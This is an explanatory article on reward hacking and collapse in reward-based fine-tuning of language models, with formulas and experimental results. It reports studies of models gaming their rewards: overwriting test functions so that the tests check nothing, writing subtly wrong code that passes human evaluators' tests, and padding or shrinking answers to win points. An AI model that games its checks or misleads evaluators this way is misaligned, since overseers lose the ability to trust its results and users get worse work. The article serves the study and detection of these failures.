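# Reward hacking and collapse in reward-based fine-tuning, and how adversarial testing can detect them early

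## How reward-based fine-tuning works, and what hacking and collapse mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, after which it can continue a document but often fails to answer a simple question. They then fine-tune it, training it further towards the behaviour they want. In reward-based fine-tuning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward only approximates what people want, and reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward by exploiting the difference.

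### The training loop

Many current recipes descend from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine model answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. In the last step, which used no human labels, the first model answered 31,000 prompts, the second scored the answers, and an algorithm updated the first to score higher.

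Hacking arises in that last step. Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each iteration, the software draws a batch of prompts, samples one or more answers to each from the policy, and scores them. It then computes each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the answer scored than expected. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the next iteration samples from the updated policy.

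*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode and the score applies to the answer as a whole. If an answer contains a sound argument and a flattering opening, and the flattery earned the points, the update can still make both more likely.

The score used in the training loop is the *proxy reward*. *True quality* is what the developers want that score to measure, and nobody observes it directly. Developers estimate it by asking people, running tests not used in training, or consulting a stronger evaluator than the one in the loop. These estimates also have errors. For example, InstructGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

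### Where the score comes from

InstructGPT's scorer was a *reward model*, a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Reward models learn from comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(x, a) be the score of answer a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b then depends only on the difference between their scores:

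P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Where people preferred a to b, the reward model's training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

averaged over all the comparisons. In words, the loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the scores have them in the wrong order. A winner 2 points ahead contributes a loss of 0.13; a winner 2 points behind contributes 2.13.

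This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 7 means little by itself, and the InstructGPT paper therefore shifted its scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A rising score during training shows that the reward model ranks the new answers above the old ones, but the score does not directly measure their quality.

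For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the submitted code against a suite of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is hard to dispute on what the program checks, but the check can be narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a program that checks only final answers cannot distinguish a rigorous derivation from a guess with a fabricated derivation attached.

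Much of what people ask of an assistant can't be checked with a test suite, so developers may use a *judge model*, a language model that reads the prompt and marks the answer. It often marks against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A rubric for a medical question might award two points for naming the likely cause and one for advising when to see a doctor. Judges can mark far more answers than human labellers can, but Wang and colleagues warn that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases about language, which the policy can then learn to exploit. A training run may also combine different kinds of reward. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

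### What the training maximises

With a perfect proxy reward, developers could simply maximise its average. Since they do not have one, they commonly subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, the *KL penalty*. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The first term pulls the policy towards whatever the scorer rates highly. The second charges it for making answers likelier than they were at the start: an answer that has become eight times likelier carries a charge of β × log 8, or about 2.1β. Developers choose β, and a larger value holds the policy closer to where it began.

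Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off, which depends heavily on β. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. An *exploit* is a kind of answer or action that the proxy reward overrates. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and it scores one point more than everything else. The best policy then produces it about 0.3 percent of the time if β is 1, but 96 percent of the time if β is 0.1. A real run may stop long before it reaches these rates.

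According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. The reward model's scores should be most reliable on such answers. But the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it penalizes a real improvement as much as an equally distant exploit. Some recipes omit the KL term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems under a rule-based checker.

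*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the score that the policy can expect. The advantage is roughly the score obtained minus that prediction. PPO divides the probability of the sampled text under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. To keep each update small, it clips the ratio. With a clipping limit of 0.2, PPO gains nothing from raising the probability of an answer that scored above the prediction by more than 20 percent, or from lowering the probability of one that scored below it by more than 20 percent. Each new round of sampling starts a new comparison with the current policy, so clipping slows the policy's change without limiting the total change over a whole run.

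*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, does away with the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt, a *rollout group*, and the group itself sets the expectation:

advantage = (answer's score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a programming problem and one passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.58. If three answers pass and one fails, each passing answer gets only +0.58 and the failing one gets −1.73. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, so the recipe in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) updates only on samples with a nonzero advantage.

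The calculation uses only the scores. If the single passing answer passed by tampering with the tests, its advantage is still +1.73, and training pushes the model toward it more strongly than if more answers had passed.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example of reward hacking that doesn't involve a language model. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. An agent trained on those points found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The points were the proxy reward, racing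 well was the true quality, and circling the lagoon was the exploit.

*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality and may lower it. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires the true objective to get worse, and stricter formal definitions also exist. The wider definition has the advantage of covering the common case of an assistant whose answers grow longer and earn more reward without becoming more useful.

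Neither version requires intent. An answer is an exploit when its proxy reward does not match its true quality, so a wrong answer with a low score is not a hack. Establishing that hacking has occurred therefore requires evidence beyond the proxy reward, such as a person's judgment, a hidden test or an inspection of how the answer earned its score.

### Four things called collapse

*Utility collapse* is a sharp fall in true quality during training while the proxy reward stays high or keeps rising. It is the severe form of hacking, and probably not the typical one. Wang and colleagues write that for large models the failure "rarely looks like total task collapse" and that more often the policy learns to look good under evaluation. A developer who watches only for a sudden drop in quality may therefore miss a slow divergence between quality and reward.

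*Diversity collapse* is the narrowing of a policy's outputs to a few high-scoring forms, and it can happen even when the reward is flawless. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if training maximises only reward, the optimum puts all the probability on a single best-scoring text. A model rewarded only for being inoffensive could get the highest score by repeating one harmless sentence. Researchers can track the narrowing through entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability) or how often outputs repeat. The KL penalty counteracts collapse because the best policy under the penalty is a reweighted version of the starting model and keeps some of its variety.

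Diversity collapse and hacking can also be the same event. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses training without an answer key, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer among the policy's own samples and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that the policy converges on whichever answer it already favoured. The policy's answers become less diverse whether or not that answer is right, and if it is wrong, the policy still earns full reward for giving it.

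In *degenerate or unstable training*, the output becomes repetitive, garbled or extremely short. The proxy reward often falls too, so the problem is visible in ordinary training charts. This failure is sometimes hard to distinguish from utility collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports experiments using GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty for long wrong ones. A run counted as collapsed when its average reasoning fell below a set length (500 tokens, or word fragments, on the MATH-500 benchmark) and its accuracy stayed at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 consecutive steps. Every setting with the penalty collapsed, even at the smallest weight of 0.01. Removing the penalty eliminated the main cause of collapse but did not guarantee stability. The shortening resembles hacking, because a wrong answer gains reward under the penalty by getting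 shorter, but the collapse criterion does not include the total reward and so cannot distinguish a hacked run from a degenerate one.

That paper calls the event "reward collapse", but the term already had another meaning. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song et al., 2023) uses it for a defect of the reward model in which, after long training on rankings, the model gives the same distribution of scores to the answers for every prompt. The distribution should depend on the prompt. Scores for answers to a request for a short story should spread over a continuous range, while answers to a question about the capital of New Zealand are right or wrong and should score high or low.

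This happens because a ranking loss depends only on the order of the answers, not on the prompt. For three ranked answers with scores restricted to between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the three pairs is smallest when the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. These scores are the same whether the answers are three stories or one correct capital and two wrong ones, even though the two wrong capitals deserve the same low score. A network flexible enough to minimize the loss on every training prompt will produce the same pattern of scores each time. Song and colleagues present the effect as an empirical observation. They propose stopping the reward model's training early or using a loss that varies with the kind of prompt. Reward collapse in this sense makes the reward model a worse proxy, and it can be complete before policy training begins.

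### Groups, onset and AUC

"Group" has two meanings here. A *rollout group* is a small set of answers sampled for one prompt and scored against each other. A *data group* is a subset of the training prompts or examples, such as all the geometry problems or all the hard ones. *Group reweighting* changes how much each data group counts in training, usually to give more weight to the groups where the model does worst. Changing the weight of individual answers inside a rollout group is a different operation, though the two sometimes have similar names.

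A check gives early warning of hacking if it raises an alarm before *onset*, the first training step at which the share of hacked answers passes a stated threshold, such as half. Whether an alarm counts as early can depend on the threshold. Suppose that 4 percent of answers are hacked at step 100, 30 percent at step 200 and 60 percent at step 300, with no measurements in between. Onset is step 300 if the threshold is half and step 200 if it is a quarter, so an alarm at step 250 is early by the first definition and late by the second. Onset also varies by chance, so the lead time between alarm and onset in one run is weak evidence about the next. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, heavier penalties tended to shorten the reasoning faster, but collapse did not begin in order of penalty size, which the paper attributes to fluctuations early in training.

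Detectors of hacking usually give each answer a suspicion score. A common measure of their accuracy is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every exploit above every genuine answer has an AUC of 1. If two exploits score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the exploit scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

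The AUC compares one exploit with one genuine answer, so it ignores how rare exploits are, and they may be very rare early in training. For example, flagging 90 percent of exploits and 10 percent of genuine answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9. If 10 of 1,000 answers are exploits, a detector with these rates flags 9 exploits and 99 genuine answers, so only one in twelve flagged answers is an exploit.

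## Why a flawed reward gives rising scores and falling usefulness

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between ordinary answers, then use it to train the policy to produce answers with unusually high scores. In those comparisons, the longer, more confident or more agreeable answer may well have been better on average. Optimisation pushes these traits beyond the range the comparisons covered. The score keeps rising there, but the traits become less closely linked to quality and can start to make answers worse.

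### What a reward model picks up from comparisons

Liu and colleagues write the last step of a reward model as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). φ is the list of numbers, or features, with which the network represents the prompt and answer (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and η is a list of weights. Fitting the weights to comparisons amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. A feature therefore gets weight if it helps predict which answer people chose, even if it wasn't the reason they chose it.

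Suppose length is the only feature, the two answers in each comparison differ by 100 words, and people choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting weight is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points per 100 words. An answer 1,000 words longer than the other then scores about 4.1 points more, a predicted 98 percent chance that people prefer it. But nobody compared answers that far apart, and the extra 1,000 words may be padding. Real reward models combine thousands of features and may treat length less crudely, but they also have to extrapolate beyond the comparisons they were trained on.

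Reward models also rely on length more than their training data would suggest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets in which the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter. Yet the trained reward models' scores had correlations with answer length of 0.55 to 0.72. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, the reward model predicted people's choices 61.5 percent of the time. After the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

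Length is only the easiest of these traits to count. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, and that this number still reflects superficial traits. Their examples include sycophancy (agreeing with the user), an authoritative tone and polished formatting. Training can usually increase these traits more easily than it can improve reasoning.

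### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward form a *hackable* pair if the available policies include some π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

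Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards a clean attic and a clean bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, no set of clean rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

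That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and earns 0.5 from the proxy. A policy that always cleans only the attic is worth 1 and earns 1. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that may randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. Restricting the set to policies that already score close to the best on the proxy doesn't change this. Any finite list of policies, however, allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

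The theorem is discouraging because it applies to policies that randomise, as language models do. But its definition of hackability is strict. A tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one, and reversals count even between policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy separately before deployment.

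### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes during training. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score as the measure of true quality.

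They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy stays as it is, and the software draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. For both, they measured the distance travelled as

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

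best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a controls the early gains, and b controls how soon they turn into losses. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy reward model and its data.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, 1.25 above its starting level, and returns to that level at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about n = 1,400 answers per prompt, while reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion. At n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, d is about 3.2 and quality in this example is still 1.16 above its starting level. Best-of-n therefore tends to show the start of a decline but not the collapse. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its quality curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to the starting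 level at about 2.7 times that value of d. However, distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same change in score.

The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, although the researchers found no formula that predicted it well. They predicted the gold score more successfully. The best-of-n curve they chose using data up to n = 1,000 also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

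Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, quality rises by only half a point for each point gained in score, but it never declines as the score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. In other experiments in the same setting, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

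Their results also cover two common remedies, a KL penalty and a larger policy. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. Quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and at a given distance the penalty raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in the gold score. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

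The study used GPT-3-era models and a single family of prompts, so later replications matter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation, because the preferences still act as a proxy and the policy can overfit their superficial features.

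### How much of the gain is length and tone

If optimisation amplifies superficial traits, controlling for those traits should remove much of the reward gained in training. Singhal and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on their three datasets. They grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared scores within each bin, so that any gain within a bin came from something other than length. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length.

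| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (open questions, human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the model before PPO, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. On this measure, the learned reward added almost nothing beyond what a length target achieved. Stack looks better partly because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

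Simulated annotators may favour long answers, which would raise the win rates of both kinds of training, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight samples from the original model gave longer answers than length-only PPO did, yet won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD. Training for length evidently changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive text by discouraging repetitive filler.

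They also tried to stop answers from growing longer by tripling the KL penalty, discarding long answers, subtracting points for length or rescaling the reward. In the runs that trained successfully, answers were still longer than before PPO, the reward was always lower than under standard PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred the answers to those from standard PPO in only 41 to 49 percent of cases. Changing the reward model worked better. The best variant cut the correlation between score and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without losing accuracy, which suggests the reward model is the main source of the length bias.

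Evidence on tone is weaker. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters and the 160,800 comparisons used in its safety training. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points of reward each feature was worth. Harmlessness, which the developers wanted, was worth 2.09 points, but eloquence, which they had not asked for, was still worth 0.81, down from 1.40 before the model trained on this dataset.

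The same reward model contradicted the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. This is an imperfect measure of its errors because some of the human labels were probably noise. On the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the humans both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans only 34 percent of the time. In a cleaner test on a random 1 percent of the pairs, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite the answers in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. The odds of a new disagreement were 13 percent higher where the preferred answer had become less positive in tone. This effect is small on ordinary text, but optimisation would favour rewrites that exploit it much more than a random rewrite does.

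### Adding several rewards together

Developers often counter such side effects by adding a second reward, such as a bonus for brevity alongside a reward for correctness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum can be hackable even when each reward measures something the developers want. The problem comes from combining a reward that is hard to earn with one that is easy to earn.

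Li and colleagues model a policy that can answer in two ways and earns one point for correctness and one for brevity. The short way always earns the brevity point and is correct with probability η. The careful way is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and earns the brevity point with probability η. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the short way averages 1.1 points and the careful way 1.01, although the short way is correct only 10 percent of the time and the careful way 91 percent. The difference in average reward is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so the short way scores higher whenever the careful way sometimes fails (ρ < 1) and the two goals do not coincide perfectly (η < 1). Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the policy ends up answering the short way every time, even if it initially favoured the careful way.

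Real training runs behaved much the same way. With correctness as the only reward, Qwen3-4B solved 63.4 percent of held-out mathematics problems in at least one of four attempts, using 310 tokens on average. Adding a point for answers under 200 tokens lowered the success rate to 22.0 percent and the average length to 9 tokens, as the model gave just a guess in the required format. A deliberately faulty second reward for negative final answers lowered the success rate to 4.1 percent, and practically every answer was negative. In programming, a reward for running in under 3 milliseconds produced programs that exited immediately.

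Giving the second reward less weight did not reliably work. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B still exploited the brevity reward but not the negative-answer reward, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B exploited both. GRPO's scaling explains much of this. If none of four answers to a hard problem is correct and one is short, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, so the short answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would.

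Li and colleagues propose *trust-anchored gating*, which gives the second reward only when the first is satisfied. At their settings, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. To choose the anchor, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least per token, on the theory that a reward with an easy exploit moves the policy toward behaviour it almost never showed before. This rule selected correctness in every setting they tried. With the brevity reward added this way, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 percent of problems in 175 tokens, which is 5 percentage points below training on correctness alone, with answers 44 percent shorter. The programming tests showed almost no loss, and the method also worked on Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

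So the gate works when one reward is trustworthy and clearly the most important. All the second rewards were synthetic, and correctness was checked against known answers or test suites. If the anchor reward has a loophole, the gate doesn't protect against it, because an answer that exploits the loophole also earns the bonus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can be unsound even when the policy moves only a little. The method also doesn't handle tasks with several equally important goals, which are the usual case for a general assistant.

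### Whether a better reward model removes the problem

Gao and colleagues tested whether larger reward models and more training data would prevent the decline in quality. As the proxy reward model grew, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the model's parameter count, so quality peaked higher and later. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. But quality still peaked and then fell. Combining several reward models also helps only partly, because models that share an error will all overrate the same answers.

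Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy reached. This peak score grew with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40 percent.

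The theory behind the rule treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of N normally distributed values grows only as √(2 log N), and a policy cannot pick reliably among answers about which the data give no information. The safe KL distance should therefore grow with log M. In the results, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fits better for the larger ones. In either case, the returns from increasing M diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy, so the rule still needs testing in a full training run.

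Collecting fresh data during training may help more than starting with a larger batch. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times along the way adds b·d·log k to final quality. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, a policy at d = 10 would gain 5.4 from one reward model and 8.2 from four used in succession. They projected this effect from their curve, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, and did not run the experiment.

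All of these improvements make the reward model match its labels more closely, but the labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, because a gold model is right by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares human verdicts with known correct answers before and after training on human feedback. The training was standard, and the reward was not designed to be hacked. On programming tasks, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators devised. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. A reward model that perfectly predicted those evaluators' approval would have given the faulty programs the highest score.

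## How a rare exploit comes to dominate training

A proxy reward can overrate some kind of answer without harming training, as long as the policy never produces that kind of answer. An exploit takes over when the policy samples it, it outscores the other answers in its rollout group, and the update makes the policy more likely to sample it again.

### From one sample to most of them

Suppose that 1 percent of the policy's answers are exploits. A rollout group of G answers then contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^G, which is 15 percent for a group of 16 and 47 percent for a group of 64. A training step covers many prompts, and with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, the chance of at least one exploit is 92 percent. Over 200 such steps the policy writes 51,200 answers, so even an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should turn up about five times.

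What a sampled exploit gains depends on the rest of its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out GRPO's advantage for rewards of 0 or 1. If a share p of the group scores 1, then

advantage of an answer scoring 1 = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of an answer scoring 0 = −√(p / (1 − p))

One success among eight answers gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. One success among 16 gets +3.87. *Beyond Variance* (2026) calls this "rare-event amplification" and chooses hard prompts so that the policy learns from its few correct solutions, but a rare exploit gets the same boost.

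Correct answers in the same group weaken the effect. If four of the eight answers solve the problem and a fifth is an exploit, the exploit gets only +0.77, the same as each correct answer. If the other seven are all correct, the exploit gets zero. An exploit therefore gains most on prompts that the policy cannot solve.

The push toward the exploit also grows as the exploit spreads. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the sizes of the advantages in a group add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)). For a group of eight, the total is 5.3 with one success, 6.9 with two and 8 with four, and then it shrinks. Growth can be fast even when each update is small. An exploit whose probability rises by 20 percent a round goes from 1 percent to more than half in 22 rounds.

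*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group contains a single success, the part of the update that reinforces success is noisy because it rests on one answer. Early luck may therefore cause the same exploit to take off at different times in two otherwise identical runs.

The KL penalty offers less protection here than its formula suggests. Mroueh analyses an idealised GRPO without clipping, in which each round finds the best policy exactly. In each round

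new odds of scoring 1 = starting odds × e^(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

where p is the rate in the previous round. With the raw reward and β = 1, the best policy would raise an exploit from 1 percent of answers to 2.7 percent. With GRPO's scaling and the same β, one round raises it to 99.6 percent, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes the exponent about 10 instead of 1. Real updates move much less per round. On the other hand, developers can set β far lower: the test-rewriting and distillation studies described next both used 0.001.

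### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed an exploit through training. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The researchers deliberately let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests, but did not prompt them to do so.

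Training went through three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, many answers replaced the tests, but most of them gained nothing because the new tests still checked the solution, which failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly wrote ordinary solutions, few of them correct. Then it returned to replacing the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing, and this behavior dominated the rest of the run. The pattern recurred across five random seeds for both models.

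So tampering was common from the first step, but the kind that earned reward was rare at first. Someone counting tampering attempts would have seen them peak early and then fall, and could have concluded that the problem had gone away. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest problem-solving improved the model's sense of what a passing answer looks like, which made its later hacks more effective. That is possible, but the order of events is weak evidence for it.

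They have better evidence on what triggers the rebound. They suspected a shortage of honest reward, and first tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded. Llama solved fewer of them and still rebounded. In a second test, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the shorter the honest phase and the earlier the takeover, in both models. This test is cleaner because it reduces honest reward directly, and the result matches the advantage formula.

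By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked the tests in 99.9 percent of its answers to held-out problems when it had write access, and Llama did so in 78.9 percent. Wu and Tang then removed write access to measure what the models could still do. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 percent of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2 percent after training without write access. Llama solved 1.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent. This utility collapse occurred mainly on the kind of task used in training. On HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3 percent, compared with 68.2 percent without the hacking.

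### A shortcut direction, and a penalty built on it

Wu and Tang also looked for a sign of hacking inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence described satisfying a metric without doing the work and the other described doing the work. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs and called the result the *shortcut direction*. An answer's shortcut score measures how far its activations point in this direction.

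The score separated hacked answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.97. Similar directions for wordiness, formality and coding style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so the score was not just detecting a change of style. It rose with the hacking rate during training and stayed flat in runs without write access. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. Wu and Tang take this as a sign that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. But some of their shortcut sentences nearly describe reward hacking itself, so the better match is unsurprising and shows little about what else the models represent.

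Their remedy, *Advantage Modification*, lowers the reward of answers with high shortcut scores before GRPO computes the advantages. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. Where z is positive, the method comes in two versions:

subtractive: new reward = reward − αz

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α·σ(z))

Answers at or below the average keep their full reward. This stops the policy from earning extra by driving the shortcut score down.

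| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2: hacked | Llama-3.2: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed during sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, subtractive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
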